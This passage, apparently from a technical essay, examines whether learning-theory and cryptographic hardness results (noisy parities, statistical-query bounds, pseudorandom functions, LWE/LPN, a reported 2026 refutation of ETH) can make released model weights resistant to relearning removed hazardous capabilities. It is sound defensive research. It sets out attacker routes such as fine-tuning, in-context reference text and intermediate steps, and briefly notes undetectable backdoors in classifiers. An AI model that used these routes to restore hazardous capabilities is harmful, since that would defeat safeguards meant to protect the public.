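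Gaussian elimination finds such combinations in about n³ steps, or a million for n = 100. Some random examples add no information because they are sums of earlier ones, but n + 10 random examples determine S with probability above 99.9%. The attacker needs correct labels and must know that the function is a parity.

Wrong labels do a lot of damage, because errors accumulate when examples are added. If each label is wrong with probability η, the sum of s labels is right with probability

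1/2 + (1 − 2η)^s/2,

as Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, show by induction. With 10% of labels wrong, the sum A + B + D is right about 76% of the time. On 100 bits a typical combination contains about 50 examples, and its label is right with probability 0.500007.

The simplest way to learn an n-bit parity from noisy labels is to draw batches of n examples, solve each batch, and test the solution on further data until a batch proves to have no wrong labels. For 100 bits and 10% noise, about one batch in 38,000 is clean, so an ordinary laptop could do it. At 25% noise, about one in three trillion is. The number of batches needed grows exponentially with n, so noise protects a parity only if the parity is long enough for the noise rate.

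Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found a method that scales slightly better. It collects far more examples than it needs, so that it can reach each position by adding only a few of them. For n = 100, it divides the inputs into four blocks of 25 bits, draws about 134 million examples and sorts them by their last block. Adding two examples that agree on this block gives one in which the block is all zeros. After two more rounds, on the third and second blocks, only the first block can contain ones, and every remaining example is a sum of eight originals. The input 1000…0, whose label shows whether position 1 is in S, is among them with a probability of about 63%. At 25% noise, its label is right with probability 0.502, so the attacker has to repeat the procedure about a million times and take a majority vote.

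For general parities on n bits, the algorithm needs 2^(O(n/log n)) time and equally many examples, while exhaustive search has 2^n candidates to check. *Learning Parities with Structured Noise* (Arora and Ge, 2010) still described it as the best known algorithm. The algorithm also gave the first known class that is efficiently learnable despite random label noise but not from statistical queries, which is the class of parities that depend only on roughly the first log n · log log n bits. An attacker with noisy labels is therefore not limited to statistical queries, which return only averages over examples.

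Parities can also become learnable when the errors follow a known pattern. Arora and Ge consider examples that arrive in groups of ten, with at most three wrong labels per group. Any four examples from a group include at least one correct label, so the product of their error bits is zero. Each error bit is the difference between the reported label and s·x, so this gives a polynomial equation of degree four in the unknown bits of s. Replacing every product of unknowns with a new variable makes the equation linear. For n = 100 there are about four million variables, but the number grows only polynomially in n, so elimination solves the system in polynomial time. A variant of the method works even if an adversary looks at the inputs before deciding which labels to corrupt.

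A person holding the weights can lower the error rate of the data he finds by checking labels against a second source, though he does not choose the initial rate. The defender has even less influence over the error rate, since nobody can insert random errors into datasets that other people already own.

### Gradient descent that stores examples

Whether the lower bounds hold for attackers who only fine-tune depends on the network, as Abbe and Sandon proved. For any family of functions that some algorithm can learn from examples in polynomial time, there is a polynomial-size network, with suitable starting weights, on which stochastic gradient descent with one example per step does almost as well as that algorithm. The starting weights do not depend on which function in the family is the target.

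Their network consists of a circuit and a memory. The circuit is made of AND, OR and NOT gates, built from units that always operate where their activation function is flat. The derivative there is zero, so training never changes these units. The memory stores each bit as the sign of a weight. The circuit sets control units that determine which signs a gradient step will flip if the network's answer is wrong.

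When the network's output is correct, the gradient is zero and the memory cannot change, so the network would learn only from its mistakes, which are a biased selection of examples. Abbe and Sandon avoid this by choosing a label at random for each training example. The network sets up an update that would store the example with that label, then outputs the opposite label. If the random label is correct, the output is wrong and the gradient step writes the example into memory. This happens half the time for every example.

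For a parity, the memory can hold n examples of n + 1 bits each. After about 2n training examples, it holds enough to express any new input as a sum of stored inputs, and the circuit adds up the corresponding labels. The network is in effect doing Gaussian elimination, although it is trained only by gradient descent. A second version of the construction tolerates small errors in every weight at every step.

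These networks are very artificial. In the first construction the memory needs at least 10^79 units, which Abbe and Sandon call "impractically large". The number is so large because the activation function repeatedly cubes small values, and they estimate that a gentler function would reduce the minimum to around 1,000. The starting weights are a more serious problem because, unlike those of pretrained language models, they contain a complete learning algorithm written beforehand.

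An attacker can edit the weights, so he could add such a component to a released model, but he would gain little because he could just as well run the elimination in a separate program. The theorem matters more because it limits what a defender can prove. A lower bound for parities cannot cover gradient-based training in general, so it has to restrict the starting weights, the batch size, the precision or something else. Abbe and Sandon, for example, limit how many weights each step may change. If that number grows more slowly than n/log n, and each weight has only about log n bits, then for large n even 2^(n/24) steps are too few to learn a random parity. In a real attack, however, the attacker decides how many weights to train.

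### How averages reveal single examples

Larger batches do not close this gap as long as bρ, the batch size times the precision, stays below 1/8. Abbe and colleagues prove this with a procedure that extracts one example from batch averages.

Suppose the batch contains 1,000 examples and one gradient entry gives the fraction whose first bit is 1. If the error is below 1/2,000, rounding to the nearest thousandth gives the exact count. The learner picks 0 or 1 at random, each with probability proportional to its count. It then takes a new batch, looks only at the examples that begin with the chosen bit, and picks the second bit in the same way. With uniform inputs, each round halves the number of matching examples, so after about ten rounds a batch typically contains one matching example or none. When there is exactly one, the count for each remaining bit is 0 or 1, and these counts give the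 rest of the example and its label.

Thirteen binary digits of precision are enough to run the procedure on a batch of 1,000. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers have 24, which would allow batches of about two million.

The same holds if the attacker computes the full gradient on one fixed dataset of m examples at every step, provided ρ < 1/(8m). In the other direction, Abbe and colleagues can show that such training is no stronger than statistical queries, but only when mρ² exceeds roughly the number of weights times the number of steps. For a billion weights, a thousand steps and ρ = 10⁻³, that requires at least 10^18 examples, more than any realistic fine-tuning run would use.

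The attacker controls both the batch size and the precision, but he still needs a network that makes use of them. Abbe and colleagues say their construction of such a network "doesn't look anything like deep learning in current practice". They suggest that even mild restrictions on the starting weights might greatly reduce what gradient descent can learn.

### Training ordinary networks on sparse parities

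Ordinary networks with random starting weights learn parities if the hidden set is small. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on parities of 2, 3 or 4 bits out of 10, 20 or 30, with fresh random examples at every step. They used 15 main designs, including networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 1,000 units and single neurons with a sine-shaped activation function. They also varied the loss function, the distribution of the starting weights and the batch size (from 1 to 1,024).

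With at least one of four learning rates, every combination reached perfect accuracy on 8,192 test inputs within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. Small transformers, the type of network behind language models, also succeeded, but only with batches of 16 or more.

These problems are small enough that a program could try all 27,405 ways to choose 4 bits out of 30 in a moment. The interesting finding is that training time grew roughly like n^(O(k)), where n is the total number of bits and k is the number of relevant bits, and not like 2^n, even though nothing in the networks or their starting weights favoured sparse functions. That scaling is about as good as the statistical query bound allows.

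In most runs, accuracy stayed at the level of guessing for a long time and then rose abruptly. Barak and colleagues found evidence against the idea that the network searches at random until it happens to find the solution. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of a million runs did. They also found that runs with the same starting weights but different training examples finished at similar times.

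Their explanation starts from the first gradient of a single ReLU neuron whose weights all equal 1. Each input bit is +1 or −1, so the parity is the product of the k bits in S, and the neuron is active when the majority of the bits are +1. The gradient for weight i depends on how well this majority vote correlates with the label multiplied by bit i. If i belongs to S, the multiplication cancels that bit and leaves a parity of k − 1 bits. Otherwise, it adds a bit and gives a parity of k + 1 bits. The majority vote correlates more strongly with the smaller parity, so the k relevant weights receive slightly larger gradients. The difference is of order n^(−(k−1)/2), and a learner needs roughly n^(k−1) examples to detect it.

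Over many steps, training amplifies this difference. Barak and colleagues tracked this by measuring how far the weights had moved from their starting values, a distance that changed steadily while the loss was still flat. They also proved that gradient descent on an idealised network has an error of at least 49% for nearly all of training.

Suppose an evaluator tests a protected model's tamper resistance by fine-tuning it, sees no change in the loss and stops. The attack might have worked with slightly more training.

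Wrong labels are less of a problem here than for elimination. Barak and colleagues extended their results to randomly flipped labels, which an averaging learner can tolerate. They also found that networks could learn from a small dataset reused many times. These networks first memorised the training examples and only much later began to predict new ones correctly, a delay known as grokking.

On larger inputs, however, the scaling exponent got worse, possibly because the weights drift before the network has seen enough examples to identify the right bits. Making the networks wider did not bring a proportional gain in speed.

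*Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a modified gradient descent avoids this loss of efficiency. The method uses only the sign of each gradient entry and sets small entries to zero, which removes most of the noise from irrelevant bits. A network with about 2^k neurons then needs about n^(k−1) examples, compared with about n^(k+1) in the earlier theorem by Barak and colleagues. The number of steps is proportional to log n, and the number of queries is about n^k, which matches the lower bound up to logarithms and factors that depend only on k.

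For k = 5 and n = 1,000, the number of examples needed falls from about 10^18 to 10^12, ignoring smaller factors. The design assumes that k is known, because each neuron raises its input to the k-th power, but an attacker could try k = 2, 3, 4 and so on.

The attacker controls every setting in these experiments and proofs, from the optimizer to the number of steps, except k, which is a property of the target. If n is 100 and k is around 50, n^k computation is infeasible, and the attacker needs correct labels for Gaussian elimination or some other help.

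### Choosing easier inputs

The lower bounds for parities assume uniformly random inputs, which is close to the worst case for a learner. Suppose instead that each bit is a one with probability p, and count a one as −1 and a zero as +1. The average value of a bit is then μ = 1 − 2p. If the hidden set has k positions, the average of the label times bit i is

μ^(k−1) if i is in S, and μ^(k+1) if it is not.

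With uniform inputs μ is zero, so for any k above 1 both averages are zero and give the learner no information. If p is 1% and S contains 50 of 100 positions, the averages are about 0.372 for positions in S and 0.357 for the others. Fewer than 400,000 examples are enough to tell these apart reliably for all 100 positions. So 100 statistical queries recover a parity that would require an infeasible number under uniform inputs. An attacker who knows S can then predict labels for uniform inputs too.

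Barak and colleagues list several proofs that neural networks can learn parities efficiently when the input distribution is favourable. Presenting the training data in a planned order, called a curriculum, can also help. Kou and colleagues cite a 2023 result in which gradient descent uses a curriculum on a mixture of sparse and dense inputs, and the number of examples it needs grows only in proportion to n.

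The attacker can choose any inputs, but he needs a source of labels for them. He cannot get sparse inputs by filtering an existing collection of uniform ones, because the chance that a random 100-bit input has five or fewer 1s is about 6 × 10⁻²³. If he can get labels on demand from an expert, a laboratory or another model that still has the capability, he can find S with little statistical inference. He submits the 100 inputs that contain exactly one 1, and each label shows whether that position belongs to S.

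### Writing out the intermediate steps

A dense parity is hard to learn because its label depends on many bits at once. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proves that this difficulty disappears if the training data also contain partial results. In the paper's setup, the label is the parity of a hidden set containing half of the d input bits. The partial results are the parity of each pair of bits in the set, then the parity of each pair of pairs, and so on up to the label.

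With 128 input bits and 64 hidden positions, this takes 63 labels including the final answer. Each first-level label is the parity of two input bits, and there are only 8,128 possible pairs. Every later label is the parity of two earlier ones, so the extra labels turn one dense parity into a series of very sparse ones.

Wies and colleagues study a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time. During training it receives the correct result of every earlier step, but during testing it uses its own results. A mistake can therefore cause errors in later steps, but the final error is at most the sum of the errors at each step. If each of the 63 steps has an error of 0.1%, the final answer is wrong at most 6.3% of the time. Wies and colleagues prove that the number of training updates is polynomial in d and the desired accuracy, whereas gradient methods given only inputs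 and final answers need exponential effort.

The result extends to every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, since any such computation breaks down into small steps. These include functions that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn from inputs and answers alone. So cryptographic hardness does not protect against an attacker whose training data include every intermediate step.

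An attacker cannot easily produce the intermediate steps himself. In the parity example, they are parities of subsets of S, and only someone who already knows S, which is what the attacker is trying to learn, can compute them. He has to get the steps from someone who knows the answer and has published them, or from a system that will generate them.

### Putting helpful text in the context

Training data can also help without containing worked steps for each example. In *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs*, Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora (2025) put reference material before each training question and computed the loss only on the answer, so they did not train the model to reproduce the material.

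Zhu and colleagues tested this with an invented translation task. The model has to apply five translation steps to a string of letters. Each step shifts the string by one place and then replaces every pair of letters according to a secret phrasebook, which has 64 entries for an alphabet of eight letters. Each output letter depends on ten input letters. They prove that, within the statistical query framework, the number of examples needed to learn the task from inputs and outputs alone is exponential in the number of steps.

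They first taught Llama 3.2-3B, a small open-weight language model, to use phrasebooks by training it on many other randomly generated ones. Then they trained it on the target task with relevant entries from the secret phrasebooks in the context, randomly leaving some out. The model gradually stored the missing entries in its weights. By the end, it could translate with no phrasebook at all, even if only 20% of the entries had been missing at any time during training.

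This took about a tenth as many examples as ordinary fine-tuning. The advantage disappeared if the entries were wrong, if no entries were ever left out, or if the model had not first learned to use phrasebooks. A tenfold reduction is much smaller than the exponential gap in the theory, but the theory describes an idealised model and the experiment covers only five steps.

Someone with a released model can do all of this if they also have the phrasebooks, which are secret. Teaching the model to use phrasebooks requires no secret information, since random ones will do, and a general-purpose language model can already learn from many kinds of text in its context. Someone who has the secret phrasebooks could also leave the weights unchanged and put the phrasebooks in the prompt each time, as with the textbooks that restored a filtered model's knowledge of biological threats.

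### How much the attacker has to know

Defenders can reply that several of these methods require the attacker to already know a good deal about the target. This objection is strong for the partial parities and the phrasebooks, because both contain the secret itself. It is weaker for sparse inputs, where the attacker needs a source of labels but no prior knowledge of S.

The objection is even weaker against Gaussian elimination, because the attacker only needs to know that the function is a parity, and in learning theory the concept class is public. A defender could try to keep the class secret too, but the protection would then depend on the attacker failing to guess it, and the hardness theorems don't cover how likely that is.

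In principle, the attacker does not need to know what structure to look for. Abbe and Sandon point out that a single network could emulate a general method for learning any family that is learnable within a fixed polynomial limit on time and examples. One such method runs every short program on the data and keeps the one that best predicts labels it has not seen. But the number of programs doubles with each additional bit of length, so finding a learning algorithm that takes 200 bits to write down could mean trying about 10^60 programs. The search is polynomial in n, but its constant factor makes it useless in practice, so an attacker who does not know what structure to look for is much worse off than one who does.

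## Hardness proofs based on cryptography

Gaussian elimination recovers a parity because adding examples of a parity produces further valid examples. Cryptographers try to design functions with no such structure to exploit, even for an attacker who knows the whole design and lacks only a secret key. These functions lead to lower bounds on learning that apply to every efficient algorithm, including Gaussian elimination and methods not yet invented, but the bounds depend on unproven assumptions.

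### Pseudorandom functions

A pseudorandom function (PRF) is a family of functions F_K, one for each key K of ℓ bits. Anyone who has the key can quickly compute F_K(x), here a single bit, for any n-bit input x. In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined the security of such a family by a test. An algorithm D, the distinguisher, sends inputs to an oracle and receives the outputs, and it may choose each input in the light of earlier answers. The oracle uses either F_K with a random key or a truly random function, which amounts to flipping a fair coin for every new input and remembering the result. At the end D outputs 1 or 0. Its advantage is

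|Pr[D outputs 1 when the oracle uses F_K] − Pr[D outputs 1 when the oracle uses a random function]|.

The family is a PRF if the advantage of every polynomial-time distinguisher shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in ℓ. In a weak PRF, the distinguisher sees outputs only for random inputs.

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali also showed how to build a PRF from a pseudorandom generator, a procedure G that stretches ℓ random bits into 2ℓ bits that look random. G₀ and G₁ denote the two halves of its output. To evaluate the function on the input 011, one applies G₀ to the key, then G₁ to the result, then G₁ again, and outputs the first bit. Each input follows its own path down a binary tree. With 128-bit inputs the tree has 2^128 leaves, but reaching any one of them takes only 128 steps. A distinguisher that could tell the leaves from random strings could be used to tell the generator's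 output from random bits. As Qian recounts in *Information Loss Is All You Need* (2026), the construction ultimately needs only a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert.

### Why no efficient algorithm can learn one

Suppose a learner A asks for the labels of t inputs, either random or of its own choosing, and outputs a hypothesis h. Suppose also that, averaged over keys and A's own randomness, h agrees with F_K on a fraction 1/2 + γ of all inputs. Then the following distinguisher breaks the PRF:

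1. D runs A and passes each of its requests for a label on to the oracle.
2. When A outputs h, D draws a new input x uniformly at random and asks the oracle for its label.
3. D outputs 1 if h(x) equals that label, and 0 if it does not.

If the oracle uses F_K, D outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + γ. If it uses a random function, the label of x is a coin flip that has nothing to do with h, unless A had already asked about x. A asked about at most t of the 2^n inputs, so D outputs 1 with probability at most 1/2 + t/2^(n+1). The advantage of D is therefore at least

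γ − t/2^(n+1).

With 128-bit inputs and a trillion labels, the second term is below 10⁻²⁶. A learner that reached 51% accuracy would give a distinguisher with an advantage of almost 0.01 and about the same running time. If the family is a PRF, no efficient distinguisher has an advantage that large, so no efficient learner reaches 51% accuracy.

The proof uses A as a black box, so it holds whether A uses gradient descent or elimination, whatever precision it computes with, and whatever kind of program h is. D also forwards any inputs A picks, so the proof covers learners that choose their own inputs. Such a learner can identify a parity from the labels of the 100 inputs with a single 1, but no choice of inputs helps it learn a PRF.

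Pretraining on material unrelated to the secret does not help much either. If the best attack is to try every 128-bit key, learning from scratch takes about 3.4 × 10^38 evaluations of the function, and even a training run of 10^27 operations is negligible by comparison.

About 140 one-bit labels almost always determine a 128-bit key, so the obstacle to learning is purely computational. The theorem does not cover an attacker who obtains the key or sees the intermediate values of the computation. Wies and colleagues proved that any efficiently computable function is learnable when the learner is given such intermediate values.

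Nobody has proved that PRFs exist. A proof would also show that P differs from NP, which complexity theory is far from doing. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) points out that nobody has even proved that some function in NP needs circuits whose size grows faster than linearly with the input length. The lower bound on learning therefore assumes that PRFs exist, while the statistical query bound for parities is unconditional.

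### From ciphers to small neural networks

If a concept class contains a PRF, anyone who could learn the class could learn the PRF. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used cryptography in this way to show that some classes are hard to learn whatever form the hypothesis takes. Later researchers looked for progressively simpler classes that still contain such a function.

Neural networks enter through threshold circuits, in which each gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. Two ReLU neurons can do the work of such a gate. If s is the number of ones among the inputs and θ the threshold, then

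max(0, s − θ + 1) − max(0, s − θ)

is 1 when s is at least θ and 0 otherwise. A threshold circuit with a few layers thus becomes a ReLU network with as many hidden layers and about twice as many units. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold had already built PRFs that threshold circuits of constant depth can evaluate, assuming that factoring or a related problem is hard. So some small networks of constant depth compute functions that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples, if the assumption holds. The type of gate matters. Circuits of constant depth with only AND, OR and NOT gates are learnable from uniform examples in quasi-polynomial time, which is only slightly more than polynomial.

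In 2022 Sitan Chen, Aravind Gollakota, Adam Klivans and Raghu Meka reduced the depth needed for hardness to two hidden layers, with Gaussian inputs and perfectly correct labels. They proved a superpolynomial lower bound for statistical-query learners without any assumption, and a bound for all efficient learners that assumes a problem called learning with rounding is hard. Qian has since proved hardness for two-hidden-layer networks with inputs drawn uniformly from a finite grid. The theorem also covers quantum algorithms, and Qian's main results have computer-checked proofs.

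Even simpler functions can be hard to learn. A junta is a function that depends on only k of its N input bits, such as a sparse parity. A learner can try every set of k bits, which takes time N^(O(k)). For 10 relevant bits out of 1,000, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 sets. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) proves that no learner can do much better when k is about log N, under a strong assumption about how hard noisy equations are to solve. Under that assumption, no learner runs in time N^(o(log N/(log log N)²)), even if it only has to beat chance.

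Vardi's bound applies to learners that must work on every input distribution, so a learner that only has to work on uniform inputs could still be fast. This matters for tamper resistance because an attacker needs to succeed only on the data he has. Kharitonov, and later Qian, proved that learning is hard even on uniform inputs.

We can also conclude little from these theorems about networks that people train for ordinary purposes. The hard networks in each theorem have a secret built into their weights. The theorems show that one cannot always copy a small network from its inputs and outputs, but a network trained on biology texts may be nothing like the hard examples.

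### Noisy equations as a source of hardness

In the learning parity with noise (LPN) problem, an attacker receives a random binary matrix A and a vector of labels As + e, computed modulo 2. The vector s is secret, and each entry of e is 1 with probability η, which flips the corresponding label. The attacker must find s or distinguish the labels from random bits, and the two tasks are equally hard up to polynomial factors. If LPN is hard, no efficient algorithm can learn parities from noisy labels, even if it uses more than averages over the examples.

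But this does not help a developer when the attacker's labels are correct. Cryptographers avoid this problem by building functions that have no noise in their labels but are still hard to learn if LPN is hard. Ding, Jain and Komargodski constructed weak PRFs in this way in 2025.

Learning with errors (LWE) replaces bits with whole numbers modulo q, and flipped labels with small random errors. For example, if q = 16, the secret is (3, 7) and the input is (5, 2), the inner product is 15 + 14 = 29, which is 13 modulo 16, and the published label might be 14. Learning with rounding discards part of the answer instead of adding a random error. Its label might show only that 13 is in the upper half of the range from 0 to 15. The same input always gets the same label under this scheme, so an attacker cannot average away the rounding error by repeating a query.

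When the modulus q is moderately sized, the standard proof that learning with rounding is as hard as LWE requires fixing the maximum number of examples in advance. This is a problem for released weights because nobody can limit how many examples an attacker collects. Qian's version of learning with rounding uses a different rounding rule and keeps the same parameters for any polynomial number of examples.

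A released model needs a problem that is hard for almost every random key. The evidence that LWE is hard in this sense is unusually strong, because an efficient algorithm for random instances would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for certain problems on every lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions), including the hardest. The evidence for LPN is weaker, particularly when few labels are wrong.

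*Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, June 2026) improves on earlier proofs. Someone with a program that solves random noisy equations can use it on an arbitrary set by adding up random groups of the given equations until the sums look random. Earlier proofs required the sums to be almost exactly uniform, which takes groups of about n/log n equations, and the errors accumulate. For n = 10,000 and an error rate of 1.8%, groups of about 750 give labels that are wrong with probability within about 10⁻¹² of one half. These proofs therefore supported the hardness of LPN only at noise rates extremely close to one half.

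Aggarwal and colleagues require only that no efficient algorithm can tell the sums from uniform ones, so smaller groups are enough. If an algorithm can tell them apart, it solves a decoding problem for a companion set of equations, known as the dual code. So for every set of equations, an LPN solver helps with one of two problems. If no efficient method can do this for all sets, LPN is hard at noise rates of n^(−α) for any constant α below 1.

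With α = 1/2 and n = 10,000, only 1% of labels are wrong, a rate that a carefully made dataset could have. Finding a batch of 10,000 equations with no errors by repeated drawing would still take about 4 × 10^43 batches. However, Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about a code and its dual is non-standard and that nobody seems to have studied it independently.

### A model with masked answers

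A developer could try to use a PRF directly. Suppose the original model can answer a set of hazardous questions, and the developer wants approved laboratories to have the answers while everyone else gets only the general model. The developer draws a random 128-bit key K and uses the PRF to produce a string of mask bits for each question x, as long as the answer y(x). The release contains

c(x) = y(x) ⊕ mask_K(x),

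where ⊕ flips every answer bit whose mask bit is 1. If the answer is 1011 and the mask 0110, the release shows 1101. A laboratory with the key computes the mask and flips the same bits back.

The developer has to mask the answers before release. A network that computed y(x) and then applied the mask would not protect the answers, because an attacker with the weights could read y(x) from the layer before the mask, or read K. We therefore assume the release consists of weights θ, made without the hazardous data, and a table of masked answers.

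If the masks were truly random, the table would be random bits with no connection to the answers. An attacker who does noticeably better with the real table than with random bits can therefore tell the PRF from a random function. For any goal whose success one can check efficiently,

Pr[success with θ and the table] ≤ Pr[success with θ and random bits] + ε,

where ε is the best advantage against the PRF that the attacker's computing power allows. If trying keys is the best attack, somebody who can test 2^80 of them has an ε of about 2^−48, or 4 in 10^15. Testing all 2^128 keys at 10^18 per second would take about ten trillion years.

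The protection holds even if some answers become public. An attacker who knows y(x) for 5,000 questions can work out the masks for those questions, but predicting another mask from them would be a successful attack on the PRF. The developer must not use a mask twice, however, because if a later release masks a corrected answer with the same bits, an attacker can combine the two tables to see exactly which bits changed.

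None of this makes relearning harder, because the developer has encrypted only one copy of the capability. The attacker can discard the table, collect questions and answers from textbooks and fine-tune θ on them. If that took 50 steps without the table, it takes at most 50 steps with it. The function c is hard to learn, but the attacker wants y, which is as easy to learn as before.

The PRF theorem would limit relearning only if y itself looked random to someone without the key, and useful capabilities generally don't look random. Cryptographic structure can also be built into the weights. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to give classifiers backdoors that no efficient test can detect, under standard assumptions.

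### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Assumptions of this kind sometimes fail. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set so that a list of conditions all hold, where each condition is an OR of at most three variables or their negations. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. *Complexity of k-SAT* (Impagliazzo and Paturi, 1999) introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which implies that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

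In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it. OpenAI's algorithm, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), takes time

2^(O(n log log n/√(log n))),

multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the formula. The exponent grows more slowly than any constant multiple of n. OpenAI supplied a computer-checked proof, and within about a month Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary one of 18 pages, which Cook describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

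Some theorems about learning relied on ETH. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning Monotone Classes* (Bshouty, 2023) cites one by Koch, Strassle and Tan about functions with a short description as a decision tree or as a DNF (an OR of ANDs). Assuming that ETH holds even for randomized algorithms, they ruled out learners that run in time n^(Õ(log log s)), where s is the size of the description and the tilde hides smaller factors. The new algorithms refute the randomized hypothesis too, so the theorem no longer supports any conclusion about hardness. The same is true of a bound on learning monotone formulas, which use no negations.

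These losses matter little for tamper resistance, because both results restrict the form of the hypothesis. Koch, Strassle and Tan considered only learners that output a DNF, whereas an attacker can use any program. Vardi's theorem on juntas and decision trees, which appeared after the refutation and relies on LWE, has no such restriction.

Some of the older results may be salvageable. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, return to a 1990 hypothesis that no algorithm solves satisfiability in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0, where L is the length of the formula. The new algorithms do not contradict this hypothesis, and many lower bounds still hold under it with slightly smaller exponents. But it is too coarse to separate running times whose exponents differ only by logarithmic factors. Brunner and colleagues also describe a proposal by Xiaoyu Li,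 in a note on learning theory, to assume that satisfiability takes more than 2^(L/(log L)^c) steps. The October algorithms rule this out for c below 1/2 and leave larger values open.

PRFs never depended on ETH. A PRF only has to resist polynomial-time attacks, and 2^(n/√(log n)) still grows faster than any polynomial. P versus NP remains open, and even a proof of ETH would not have shown that PRFs exist, because ETH concerns the hardest formulas, whereas a PRF must be hard to break when its key is random.

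The October algorithms rule out full exponential security for local generators. Each output bit of a local generator depends on a constant number k of the n seed bits, so it gives at most 2^k conditions on those k bits. Together, these conditions form a satisfiability problem with only n variables, which the algorithms can solve in time 2^(o(n)) to recover the seed. Daniely and Vardi used local generators in 2021 to prove that shallow networks are hard to learn, but their proof still holds because it needs security only against polynomial-time attacks.

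### What a faster 3-SAT algorithm does to key search

An attacker can turn the search for a PRF key into a 3-SAT problem. He takes a circuit for the function, fixes the inputs and outputs he has observed, and treats the key bits as unknowns. Then he introduces a fresh variable for every gate. For a gate z = x OR y, Brunner and colleagues give the three conditions

(NOT x OR z), (NOT y OR z), (x OR y OR NOT z),

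which hold together exactly when z has the correct value. If the key has ℓ bits and the circuits contain S gates in total, the formula has m = ℓ + S variables.

A 2^(o(m)) algorithm saves time only if its exponent is below ℓ, since trying every key takes 2^ℓ steps. Formulas from circuits have a bounded number of conditions per variable, and for these OpenAI proved the slightly better exponent C·m/√(ln m), for some constant C. The attack therefore gains only when

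m < ℓ·√(ln m)/C.

The square root grows so slowly that m has to be about linear in ℓ. If the circuit has ℓ² gates, the exponent is close to ℓ², and the attacker would do better to try every key. A function with one output bit is worse for the attacker, who needs about ℓ examples to determine the key, and so ℓ copies of the circuit. The favourable case is a function that produces about ℓ output bits with a number of gates proportional to ℓ.

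AES, the most widely used cipher of this type, has a circuit of roughly 30,000 gates for a 128-bit key. With C set to 1, the bound on the running time is about 2^9,400, compared with 2^128 for trying every key. Even for an ideal target with ten gates per key bit, the condition holds only if √(ln m) exceeds 11, which requires a key of more than 10^51 bits.

The real constants are much worse than 1. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) works through OpenAI's proof for formulas with a bounded number of conditions per variable. The proof guarantees a gain over trying every setting only when the total number of variables and conditions has more than a billion binary digits.

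*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) improved the analysis of Anthropic's method and compared it with the best earlier algorithms. With one condition per variable, the method becomes faster than those algorithms at about 2^420 conditions, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For general formulas, the estimated crossover is at about 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables. Majdoddin also found that, judging by the main term of the running time, no algorithm in a broad class containing this method can beat the earlier ones on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables, though other kinds of algorithm could.

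Even a much stronger algorithm that solved 3-SAT in 2^(√m) steps would not threaten AES with a 128-bit key, because the bound would be about 2^173. It would reduce the security of a design with a longer key and a similar number of gates, though, so the designer would have to enlarge the circuit as well as the key.

### Lattices, noisy parities and elliptic curves after October 2026

The direct route through 3-SAT does not threaten LWE either. In Vardi's version, q is n², so the secret is n numbers of about 2·log₂ n bits each, and encoding the secret alone takes about 2n·log₂ n variables. With that many variables, the October bounds no longer give a running time below 2^n. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) makes the same observation about graph problems whose natural encodings need about n log n variables.

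An LPN equation involves about half of the n secret bits, so encoding n random equations in the obvious way takes on the order of n² gates. The resulting bound is far above 2^n, and no attack on LPN based on the refutation seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The algorithm by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman already breaks LPN in less than fully exponential time when the attacker has plenty of examples. Aggarwal and colleagues also list an attack that needs only slightly more than n examples and takes time 2^(O(n/log log n)). Designers allow for such attacks by choosing a larger n.

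Elliptic-curve cryptography fared worse. Its security depends on the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find how many times a point on a curve must be added to itself to reach another given point. The best general attacks had taken exponential time, about 2^128 operations for the widely used curve P-256. kjfriedo's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* reports that at the end of October researchers in Bochum, including Akshima and Kiltz, posted an algorithm for curves over b-bit prime fields with expected running time 2^(O(b/(log b)^(1/4))). The algorithm builds on the refutation of ETH. Since the known circuits for this problem are much larger than linear in b, it shows that an attack can benefit from the new methods without the direct encoding. The argument about circuit size therefore rules out only attacks that use that encoding.

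No one has shown that the curves are weaker in practice, and nobody has publicly recovered a key this way. In *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, Satoru Kanno (菅野) examined a related deterministic algorithm that Liu, Zhang and Ren posted on 24 November. For P-256, a single step of the algorithm takes far more computation than the entire standard attack, so Kanno sees no reason to change the estimate of about 128 bits of security. Quantum computers are a clearer danger. On a large enough quantum computer, Shor's algorithm solves discrete logarithms and factoring in polynomial time, which would break the PRFs of Naor and Reingold. A developer cannot recall published weights, so lattice problems or a conventional cipher would be a safer foundation.

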